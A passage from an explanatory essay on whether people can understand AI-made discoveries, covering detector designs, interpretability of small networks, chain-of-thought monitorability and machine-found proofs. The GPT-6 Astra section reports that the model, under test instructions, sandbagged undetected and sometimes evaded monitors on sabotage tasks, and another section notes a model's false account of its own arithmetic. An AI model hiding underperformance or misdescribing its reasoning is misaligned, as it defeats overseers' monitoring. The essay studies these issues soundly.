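The average gains are smaller, at 1.6 times for supernovae and 4.1 times for the aftermath of neutron-star mergers. Even so, a detector 4.1 times as sensitive can pick up the same kind of event from 4.1 times as far away. It therefore covers about 4.1³, or 69, times the volume of space and should record about 69 times as many events.

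These predictions come from Finesse, an open-source simulator that gravitational-wave physicists use. Anyone can run the published designs through it, but how useful the results are depends on what it is asked to calculate. When the team calculated sensitivity at too few frequencies, Urania produced designs that were very sensitive at exactly those frequencies. Using 100 frequencies helped prevent this.

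The main comparisons also leave out noise from heat. This noise was unacceptably high in some of the simplified designs, so the team redesigned them with longer light paths. Adhikari gave Quanta Magazine a more modest figure, saying LIGO would have been 10 or 15 percent more sensitive all along if its builders had had the program's insights.

### How much of the design did anyone understand?

Adhikari said the first designs looked like "alien things", with no sense of symmetry or beauty. Even after the team cleaned them up, he would have called the result ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. Krenn and Champion write that after half a year of analysis, the team still did not understand the "underlying big picture". They could calculate by hand or with software that the designs worked, but they did not know why.

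In the more optimistic 2023 preprint, the team says it could "conceptualize" the designs and explains three simplified ones in some detail. In most of the designs the team examined, the lasers feed the arms from the sides instead of through a beam splitter at the corner. If two lasers are exactly out of step and a mirror closes one exit of the corner beam splitter, the laser light cancels at the other exit while the signals from the two arms add up. The all-purpose design needs two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses one 152-watt laser.

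That design also sends the light through an extra three-kilometer loop before it reaches the detector. According to Quanta Magazine, the team spent months working out what the loop was for. They concluded that it probably reduces quantum noise by a method that Russian physicists had devised decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Random fluctuations in the light push the mirrors about, which disturbs the measurement. The loop affects each frequency differently, so much of this disturbance cancels before the light is measured.

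The team could also test an explanation by changing the simulation. In the supernova design, light bounces between two mirrors that weigh only ten grams each. To see whether the mirrors' movement mattered, the team made every mirror in the simulation infinitely heavy so that light could not move it. The comparison showed that the movement made the signal about a thousand times stronger and added only a little noise.

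The team understood more than Krenn and Champion's account suggests. They knew what many of the main parts did in three of the more than fifty designs. But to make the neutron-star design simple enough to explain, they accepted a version with half the original's sensitivity. Part of the program's advantage therefore came from details missing from the explanation.

In a news report on the published paper, Micah Hanks of *The Debrief* described many of the tricks as still baffling. A later paper, *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025), whose authors include Krenn and Adhikari, trains a neural network to imitate the slow simulator. This speeds up the search for new detectors but does not by itself explain why they work. Jonathan Klimesch of the University of Tübingen says in the summary of a talk that such methods have "biases distinct from those of human experts".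 That may be one reason the designs are hard to understand, since engineers tend to arrange parts so that each has a clear purpose.

### Was the problem time, size or representation?

Both cases are consistent with the shared-knowledge view, taken literally. Given enough time, anyone who knows the physics can follow the calculation showing that a detector is sensitive. But the team wanted to understand why it is sensitive, and knowing the same laws and facts was not enough for that.

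Neither program had a line of thought for people to follow. Melvin combined parts at random and Urania adjusted numbers to raise a score, so Urania had no overall explanation of the designs that the physicists were missing. A superhuman mind might design a detector for reasons it could state. The detectors are therefore better evidence about how hard some results are to understand than about whether people could follow such a mind's reasoning.

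The team spent longer on the detectors, so time alone does not explain the difference, but it may be part of the explanation. Months of work revealed the purpose of the three-kilometer loop, and a few more years might reveal the rest.

Size is a more likely cause, although the programs began with problems of similar size. Theseus started with 135 lines for six photons, and the smallest detector grid has up to 187 numbers. But nine lines are enough to produce the three wanted results, while a detector simplified that far loses much of its advantage. A detector's parts also affect each other more, because light goes back and forth between the mirrors many times and pushes some of them, so the effect of one mirror can depend on all the others.

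The graphs also helped a lot, because they let physicists count pairs of dots instead of doing a long quantum calculation. Nobody has found an equally simple picture for the detectors. Urania already removes unnecessary parts, so pruning alone is not enough to make the detectors understandable. If a better notation exists, the team has only a knowledge gap, which someone may close. The history of Theseus is encouraging, because Krenn's group began using graphs while trying to understand a design that had baffled them.

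There may also be less to explain in the detectors. The four-photon design either produces the right state or doesn't, and it works for one main reason. A detector's sensitivity is a matter of degree, and a fourfold gain could come from a dozen unrelated small improvements. In that case there would be no overall explanation to find, which may also be true of the longest wins in chess endings.

The designs were probably also easier to understand because people had already had some of the ideas. Krenn understood the ten-dimensional design when he recognized Mandel's experiment, and Adhikari's team understood the loop when they connected it with the Russian theory. People couldn't recognize a completely new principle in this way, but the canceling false signals were apparently new, and the team understood them quickly with the help of a graph.

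Two main cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed. To isolate the effect of representation, researchers could show one group of physicists a Theseus design as a graph and another group the same design as a list of optical parts, then ask both groups to adapt it for more photons.

### If science changes its concepts

Melvin, Theseus and Urania worked within known physics. In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Matthew Carter (2026) worries about AI systems that go further. He points out that a chess engine cannot change how the pieces move, but a powerful scientific intelligence could change the basic concepts people use to describe the world. The legibility problem is his name for the risk that AI-generated knowledge becomes incompatible with human understanding.

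Carter draws on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientific revolutions replace the conceptual foundations of a field. Quantum mechanics and the germ theory of disease did this, and people took generations to adopt such ideas. AI systems might produce a comparable change in years or months. If they also do research in large communities and develop their own ways of communicating, human scientists might never catch up.

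This is a good reason not to assume that experience with chess, or with Krenn's programs, will apply to all of science. The argument that physical laws bind every mind doesn't remove this concern, because two minds that obey the same laws could describe them with very different concepts. But Carter's historical examples are all concepts that humans did learn, so they show that a new concept can create a wide knowledge gap, not that cognitive closure exists. The problem of speed that he raises would be serious even if people could eventually learn everything.

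In the comments on Asimov Press, which published the essay, one reader added that chess players at least know what a superior opponent is trying to do, whereas in science people may not know what a discovery beyond their understanding would look like, or how to tell whether it was true. Another reader replied that checking is often much easier than finding. If an AI system proposes a molecule as a cure for Alzheimer's disease, doctors can test it. If it presents a set of equations as the key to consciousness, and nobody can understand them, people have much less evidence for judging the claim.

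The detectors are more like the molecule, because physicists know what sensitivity means and could build a detector and compare it with LIGO. People can also use something for a long time without fully understanding it. Carter's example is metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people take although researchers still do not fully know how it works. He notes, however, that metformin came out of a long series of human experiments, and a discovery by an AI system might not.

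Carter proposes building systems mainly to explain AI discoveries to people, and tools to track how the concepts of AI research communities drift away from ours. He doesn't want to slow the research down.

### Interpreters and teachers

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang described a world like this in "Catching Crumbs from the Table", a one-page story that *Nature* published in 2000. Genetically modified "metahumans" have taken over research, and no ordinary human has submitted an original paper in 25 years. Some human scientists have left the field, and the rest work on interpreting what the metahumans have written.

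Krenn and Champion believe science is about to enter such a world and expect more cases like the detectors, where people can confirm an improvement without fully understanding it. They quote the story's consoling thought that the humans who invented the technologies that made metahumans possible "were no smarter than we". This is a good reason for pride, but it doesn't show that people could understand the metahumans' work, since Krenn wrote Urania and was still puzzled by what it produced.

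Krenn and Champion propose an AI system that teaches. They think asking a machine questions may work better than looking inside it, since people learn what someone else knows by asking, not by examining the other person's neurons. The teacher could explain its own discoveries or those of other systems. It would use the simulators that physicists use, draw diagrams, find new examples of the same idea, and set exercises to see how well its pupils were learning. They had not seen any practical work on this when they wrote.

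Exercises are the most valuable part of the proposal, because a fluent lesson can leave pupils feeling that they understand when they don't. For the detectors, the teacher might ask how sensitivity would change if a mirror were ten times heavier, or which part to remove first if heat became a problem. Pupils would answer without calculating, and a simulator could check their answers independently of the teacher. If they did well on designs they had never seen, they would have learned something Krenn's team did not learn in half a year of analysis.

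A teacher could not provide a short explanation if none exists, but might still help people choose a design they can work with. One of Carter's readers compared the problem to darts, where the best place to aim depends on how accurately a player throws, so a beginner should not copy an expert. Similarly, the best design for a gravitational-wave detector may depend on the people who have to align, repair and improve it for decades. They might reasonably prefer a less sensitive detector that they understand.

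Krenn and Champion also ask what would motivate scientists who had become students instead of explorers. Krenn's experience with Melvin suggests that scientists can be both. He and his colleagues changed the program's toolbox, gave it simpler problems and drew their own conclusions, including one about six photons that turned out to be wrong.

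## How neural networks reason inside and in writing, from 2023

Krenn's programs found their designs by trial and adjustment, so physicists had no reasoning to recover. A trained neural network at least has a method, because it puts every question through the same series of calculations. Researchers can record every number in those calculations, but they must then work out what the numbers mean. In one of the most complete successes, they worked out how a small network does an unusual kind of addition.

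### Adding by turning a dial

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to add modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 more than 113, so the answer is 37. The network was trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorized those and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all of the others right too, so it must have found a general method.

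The method is to turn a dial. If each step of 1 turns the pointer by 14/113 of a full circle, or about 44.6 degrees, then 100 is at 140 degrees and 50 is at 70 degrees, leaving out complete turns. Adding those angles gives 210 degrees, the position of 37.

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

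It then gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

where a and b are the numbers to add and k sets the speed of the dial. For the correct answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1, the highest value it can have.

A single dial would be unreliable. On the dial above, 29 is only three degrees from 37 and scores 0.998, almost as high as 37's score of 1. The network therefore uses five dials, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and numbers that are close together on one are usually far apart on another. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5, 29 would score 1.40 and 38 would score −1.97.

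Nanda and colleagues discovered this by applying a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves, to the network's internal numbers. The table that encodes the 113 inputs has 14,464 entries, but only six frequencies stood out in it, and later parts of the network used five of them. The network did no better than chance when the researchers removed those five, and improved slightly when they removed the other frequencies instead.

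The decoding required Fourier analysis, trigonometry and knowledge of how transformers are built, all of which a university student can learn. Nobody teaches children to add this way, but humans already knew the justification for each step, as the shared-knowledge view would predict. The researchers also used what they had learned to measure how strongly the wave method was present during training. They found that it had been growing steadily well before the network suddenly improved on new pairs.

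### Multiplication and the wrong transform

Multiplication modulo a prime number was harder to decode than addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the work to other operations, noted that the Fourier transform used for addition is specific to that task. Networks could learn modular multiplication, but applying the transform to their internal numbers showed a mix of all frequencies. Researchers took this as a sign that the networks used a different and less interpretable method.

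*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the jumble came from using the wrong transform. The networks turn multiplication into addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 (the second power) by 6 (the third), we add 2 and 3 and look up the fifth power, which is 5. This is correct because 12 is 5 more than 7. With a transform suited to powers instead of sums, only a few frequencies remain and the method becomes readable.

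The network's numbers were the same under both transforms. Someone with only the first could reasonably have concluded that the network's method was beyond human understanding, when they only lacked a suitable way to write it down.

Researchers have since decoded other types of network in this way. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in a network that generates images. But the decoding of large models is still far from complete. Based on the dimensions in Nanda's paper, his network has about 226,000 adjustable numbers, while a language model with 120 billion has about half a million times as many. Nanda and colleagues also knew exactly what their network was calculating, so they could tell when they had explained all of it. Nobody has a comparable description of everything a language model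 does.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can still trace parts of what happens in a large model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. According to *Language model mysteries revealed*, a summary of the work, the model does mental arithmetic along parallel paths, and the tracing methods capture only part of its computation.

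To add 36 and 59, one path inside the model estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works out that the sum must end in 5, because 6 plus 9 is 15. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. But if someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, and carry the 1.

The model probably learned to do addition separately from learning to describe it. Training rewarded it for correct sums, which led to the parallel paths, and it learned to describe addition from people's explanations of how they add. Nothing in that training required the description to match the calculation.

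The model's explanation justifies its answer, since anyone who follows the school method can confirm that the sum is 95. But the explanation misdescribes what happened inside the model, which could mislead someone trying to predict the model's mistakes. A child who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, while the parallel method could also produce 105 if the estimate came out too high.

This limits what people can learn by questioning a machine, as Krenn and Champion proposed doing. A machine could teach mathematics very well and still give a false account of how it does mathematics. The false account matters mainly to someone deciding whether to trust the machine's method on other problems, as with the friend who factored 8,051.

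### Why written reasoning is readable, and why it may not stay so

Many language models also reason in writing. The text a model writes while working towards an answer is called its chain of thought. Each new word can depend on everything written so far, so the model can use the text like notes on scratch paper. On sufficiently hard problems the model needs these notes, so some of its reasoning has to appear in them.

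The notes are readable at first because the model learned to write from human text, including worked solutions. Later training puts less weight on imitating that text, because developers train reasoning models mostly by rewarding correct final answers (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026, *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*). A clear step gets no more reward than an obscure one that leads to the same answer, so odd abbreviations or words with private meanings can persist. Developers also want shorter chains, because every word takes computing time, and this may lead a model to leave out steps that a reader needs but it doesn't. A different design could also let a model do more of its reasoning in its internal numbers, without writing it down. In July 2025, *Fortune* reported that 40 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, had warned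 that they might lose the ability to understand advanced reasoning models (Nolan, 2025).

Chains of thought were still very readable in 2025, by one measure. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade chains from five models on difficult science, mathematics and reasoning tests. The grader scored each chain from 0 to 4 for legibility, meaning whether the user could follow the text, and also scored its coverage, meaning whether it contained all the steps the user would need to reach the answer. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. No chain scored below 2 for legibility, and those that lost points were mostly repetitive or convoluted.

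These scores could be too favorable. The study included only problems that the models solved, so it left out any garbled chains that led to wrong answers. The grader was also a powerful language model, which might follow text that a person could not. Emmons and colleagues did check that the grader gave low scores to text they had deliberately spoiled, including imitations of a strange style that earlier researchers had found in real chains. They acknowledge that models might produce kinds of unreadable text that nobody has tested for.

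A chain gets a legibility grade of 0 if it is gibberish, but also if it is in a different language from the question. In *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (2026), a test on Italian proverbs, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about half of its chains in English and half in Italian, and sometimes switched languages partway through a chain. An Italian who knows no English would find much of this illegible, but a translator could translate it in minutes.

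### Can a weaker reasoner use a stronger one's notes?

Roytburg and colleagues measured readability by testing whether a weaker model could use the text. They collected 84,396 reasoning chains from 12 models on mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. They gave two much weaker models increasingly long openings of a chain and recorded how often they reached the right answer. The weaker models should benefit early from a chain in which the steps are explained, but only at the end from one that skips to the conclusion.

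GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but ranked eleventh for how much its chains helped. Yet Emmons and colleagues had given the same model 99.7 percent for legibility. Perhaps each sentence is clear but the steps between sentences are too large for a weak reader.

Roytburg and colleagues say in their abstract that the highest-performing and most efficient models ranked lowest, but their table is more mixed. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, came first and third for helpfulness. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was only −0.39. More capable models can write notes that help weaker readers, although training for correct answers alone does little to ensure that they do. The readers in this experiment were small language models, and people might need different kinds of help.

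A reader who follows every sentence in a chain of thought may still not know which ones affected the model's answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by stopping the chain after it and letting the model finish 50 times. A step was important if the model reached its original answer much more often when it started after that step than when it started just before.

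In one chain of thought about a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem. This didn't change its chances of reaching its final answer, which was correct. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and its chances rose from about 52 percent to about 94 percent, because one coordinate did have the wrong sign. The two remarks look equally important to someone who doesn't know where the mistake is.

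Language models that judged from the text how important each reasoning step was did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score the data allowed. Training a model for the task helped a lot with reasoning chains that ended in wrong answers, and much less with chains that ended in correct answers. The experiment did not test human readers, who might do better or worse.

Du and colleagues also conclude, less convincingly, that when a model is allowed to think at length, more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". They found that thinking at length increased the share of responses with a good chance of success at the first step from 24 to 61 percent. But they estimated this chance by letting the model write out the rest of its reasoning each time. A high estimate shows that the model can reliably work out the answer, though it may still need to write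 out its reasoning to do so.

Their method could show whether an unreadable passage helps the model. Researchers would have the model finish its answer many times from just before the passage and many times from just after it. If the success rate stayed the same, the passage probably contributed little, and there may have been no hidden thought in it to understand. If the rate was much higher after the passage, people would have a reason to try to decode the passage.

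### Unspoken words inside Claude

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to read some of the reasoning that a model does not write down, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They studied several versions of Claude. For each word or word fragment that the model can produce, they looked for a direction in its internal numbers that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand texts so that the direction would reflect the word in general rather than its use in one sentence. The results are concept vectors like those from AlphaZero, except that each is labeled with a word.

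Given the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8. Neither the phrase nor the answer contains the word "spider", but the direction for "spider" was active inside the network. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They tried similar replacements on 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate idea. The answer changed as expected in 54 percent of cases for the smallest model and 70 percent for the two larger ones.

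In another example, the model had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The directions for 21, 42 and 49 became dominant in that order as the calculation moved through the layers. A person could follow this reasoning easily, although the model wrote down only the answer.

The directions never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in the network's internal numbers. Much of the rest seems to support skills that the model uses without naming what it is doing. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside Claude as it read a Spanish passage, it said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

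This may help explain the false account of addition. A model could have words for the intermediate results, such as 21 and 42, but not for the processes that produced them. People are often in the same position. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can report the number but not how their brain retrieved it.

The findings give the shared-knowledge view some support, because at least some of a large model's silent reasoning uses ideas that people have words for. But the method only detects directions linked to words, so it cannot show how much of the reasoning uses ideas that have none. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it misses many concepts that take several words to express. An idea that no human had ever had would be even harder to find this way. The small share of variation also does not measure how much of the thinking is hidden, since a large amount of activity might do routine work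 such as keeping track of grammar.

The title refers to a theory of consciousness in which the brain broadcasts selected information to many of its parts. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Two neuroscientists who work on the theory, Dehaene and Naccache (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026), questioned the team while it was still writing, and the team ran some of the later experiments in response.

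### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing, and especially whether it is misbehaving, from its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests where OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

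OpenAI added that it had seen no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which the model had instructions to evade monitoring, so they show its abilities more than its usual behavior.

One possible cause is Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses recurrent depth, which lets it do part of its reasoning without words. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Another possible cause is Astra's greater capability, because a more capable model can solve more problems without writing out the steps, just as an adult can add 36 and 59 in their head. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Astra is much better than Sol at completing tasks without a chain of thought, and quotes OpenAI's chief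 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

None of this shows that Astra has thoughts humans could not understand. A readable chain of thought can leave out the important part, and that part might be as simple as "I will answer this question wrongly on purpose." Observers who fail to detect it lack information about the model, which is a serious safety problem but not cognitive closure.

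### A narrowing window

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warned in an editorial in *Science* in June 2026 that the opportunity to understand AI systems may be closing. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* summarizes two of their reasons. AI systems now help design and refine other AI systems, so people may do less of the work that would teach them how the systems operate. The systems are also getting better at modeling people, including their fears and need to belong, even as people's understanding of the systems declines.

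In a sympathetic response, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, Pettersen (2026) calls the editorial "deeply unsettling" and shares its concern that people will come to depend on technology they can neither understand nor govern. A more optimistic reader could point out that tools for understanding are improving too. In the same summer as the editorial, researchers decoded modular multiplication and read unspoken words inside Claude. AI systems could also speed up this research, though people would then have to check AI-generated explanations of AI systems.

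Astra's decline in monitorability supports the warning, because it shows that people can lose a source of understanding from one model to the next. But Horvitz and West fear what will happen *without* sustained efforts to keep AI intelligible, so they evidently think such efforts could succeed. Their argument is about whether human understanding of AI keeps pace with AI's progress, and it could fall behind even if people could have learned every idea in the machine.

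### Strange notation or strange thought?

If removing an unreadable passage from a chain of thought makes the model fail, researchers could have a person or another model rewrite it in plain language, then put the new version in its place. If the model still succeeded, the translation would have kept whatever the model needed, and people could study that instead. This would mean that the obstacle was the notation, as it was with DeepSeek-R1's English.

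A failed translation would be harder to interpret. The translator might have misunderstood the passage, or the model might depend on the exact wording for reasons unrelated to its meaning. An accurate translation could also be far too long for anyone to read, which would be a capacity gap. The passage would begin to look like evidence for the incomprehensibility view only if people still could not follow the translation with plenty of time and all the relevant concepts explained to them.

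Even then, someone might later find a better notation. Researchers had all of the multiplication networks' internal numbers and knew exactly what the networks were calculating, but they still thought the method was inherently messy until somebody tried a different transform.

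## Mathematical proofs by machines, up to 2026

Mathematics is the clearest test of the shared-knowledge view because every step of a proof needs a justification, whereas a neural network's internal numbers come with none. Mathematicians agree on the rules of inference, and a machine that proves a theorem has to use the same rules.

The steps in a formal proof are so small that a program can check each one mechanically. Most recent formal proofs use a programming language called Lean. A small piece of code, the kernel, checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules in the same way whether a person, a language model or a blind search found the proof. People do have to trust the kernel. But programmers have written versions of it in several languages, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in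 all of them.

Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what its author claims. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a person could redefine the whole numbers and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Once an expert has confirmed the statement, the kernel's acceptance of the proof establishes that the theorem is true, even if nobody has followed the proof.

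### Three older computer proofs

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ. They supposed that some maps need five colors and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then showed for each arrangement that a four-coloring of some smaller map would lead to one for the whole map, contradicting the assumption that it needs five colors. Mathematicians could understand the strategy but had to rely on a computer to check the individual cases.

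The Robbins problem, from the 1930s, asks whether three equations are enough to derive all of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that order and grouping don't matter in an "or". The third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x,

where + means "or" and n means "not". In 1996 a program by William McCune found a proof that they are enough, after searching for about eight days. The proof had fewer than twenty steps, so people could follow it almost immediately, but the formulas were so full of nested n's that it was hard to see where they were going. Bernd Dahn and Louis Kauffman later wrote more readable versions, Kauffman by drawing nested boxes instead of n's. These brought readers closer to grasping the proof.

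In the third case, the proof could only be checked. Suppose we color the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit red or blue, and want no three numbers of the same color to satisfy a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Their proof of the second part took up about 200 terabytes, which would take about six million years to read at one character a second. Nobody knows why the limit is 7,825, so the result resembles an entry in a chess tablebase, which gives an answer without a reason.

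### Is a checked proof enough?

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the American geometer William Thurston discussed why the proof of the four-color theorem made mathematicians uneasy. He thought they wanted to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and that their unease had little to do with doubts about the result. He saw the purpose of mathematics as advancing human understanding, and proofs as one means of doing so.

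Thurston had learned this partly from his own success. Early in his career he proved a series of important theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Other mathematicians then began to leave the field, although he thought plenty of interesting work remained. He concluded that his papers had given people answers but not the way of thinking behind them. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he spent more time explaining, and the subject grew.

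Doron Zeilberger, who lists his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, thinks mathematicians overrate proofs that humans can read, and expects computers to take over most serious mathematics. One practical argument for his view is that mathematicians use many theorems whose proofs they have never read. Thousands of published results also assume the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. A checked proof of the hypothesis would make many of those results certain even if nobody understood it.

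Mathematicians want a proof partly for the methods it contains. CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026), a commentary by a mathematician with 45 years' experience, says that the profession has come to give proofs more prestige than understanding. That did little harm while the person who found a proof usually understood it.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and the question was whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced a 166-page manuscript.

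The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* describes the fluid motion the agents constructed. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force creates a vortex that spirals inward and stretches along its axis. The core shrinks as it speeds up, and the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The total energy can stay finite because the shrinking core contains less and less fluid. If a region becomes half as wide in every direction, its volume falls to an eighth, so fluid moving through it twice as fast has half as much energy.

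This motion is easy to picture, but picturing it doesn't explain why the equations allow it. Mathematicians struggled to find the reasons in the manuscript. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't show which parts are important, which are routine, and how the ideas fit together. A reader needs all of that to understand the argument, though not to check single steps. Both mathematicians still believed the result because the Lean version had passed its check.

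A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true. But anyone who struggled through the paper in September, confident that a computer had verified it, was studying an argument the computer had not checked.

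### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that the company posed about 4,000 problems and that most results took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro. Reports differ on how many came with formal proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that OpenAI claimed to have formalized 300 of the main results.

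The others are less certain. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more. Lee's senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

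Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, was one of the first experts to read the paper. The conjecture implies that, for a large class of optimization problems, improving slightly on a standard approximation method is as hard as finding the exact answer. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), by her husband, a computer scientist, includes the messages she sent him on the evening of the release. She said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and that it cited earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not rule out its approach. The proof relies on a code, a redundant way of writing information that makes errors detectable. Such proofs usually use one of a few well-known codes, but this code was completely new to her, and she called it "alien craziness".

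Her messages record a first impression after a few hours, so they show that the proof was unfamiliar and badly explained, not that experts couldn't learn it. She had already made some progress by asking GPT-6 Astra to state what the code was supposed to achieve, which it did by combining claims from throughout the paper. She also suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. If so, people may be able to understand why the theorem is true without understanding the strange code.

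In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) tried to find out how much of the release was new by surveying 38 of its 372 groups, chosen for their famous problems. An AI system read each one, picked out up to about three devices that made the proof work, and usually searched the literature for earlier versions. The survey counted the code in the Unique Games proof as new, which agrees with Moshkovitz's reaction. More often, the devices were new combinations of known ones, or established methods used in new places. One proof applies a 1983 theorem about certain maps to an old, seemingly unrelated question about a group (in the algebraic sense).

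Xie found no new foundational theory of the kind that occasionally reorganizes a field. This is some evidence that machines have not yet started using concepts people don't have, but the judgments came from AI readings and no independent expert had confirmed them. A reader looking for up to three devices per proof could also miss something that depends on how the whole proof fits together.

Some mathematicians were using the results before they understood them. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had removed some technical difficulties from his own work. But in late November he doubted whether anyone understood the proof, which had not yet been verified, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article.

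### Two proofs that people digested

Experts have done much better with two other AI proofs. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős got many such pairs from square grids. On a grid with a spacing of 1/5, a step of 3/5 across and 4/5 up has length 1, because 9/25 + 16/25 = 1. Every point far enough from the edge has 12 others at a distance of 1. With a spacing of 1/65, each of these points has 36. He conjectured that no arrangement of points could do much better, and that for any ε above zero, however small, there would be fewer than n^(1+ε) pairs once n is large enough.

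In the same month, nine mathematicians published a shorter version of the disproof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The points of a grid come from a simple number system, the fractions together with the square root of −1. The model used an infinite sequence of larger number systems, in which numbers of size 1 become so common that the number of pairs at distance 1 grows faster than Erdős's limit. In the explicit example that Alon and colleagues give, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

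Almost all the ingredients were known. Mathematicians had already used such sequences of number systems to design codes and pack spheres, but most experts believed Erdős was right, so they had little reason to try this. Mathematicians understood the disproof well enough to see which parts it didn't need. After reading it, Will Sawin saw that a single well-chosen prime number could replace the many the model had used, and Alon and colleagues describe the original argument as unnecessarily subtle in retrospect.

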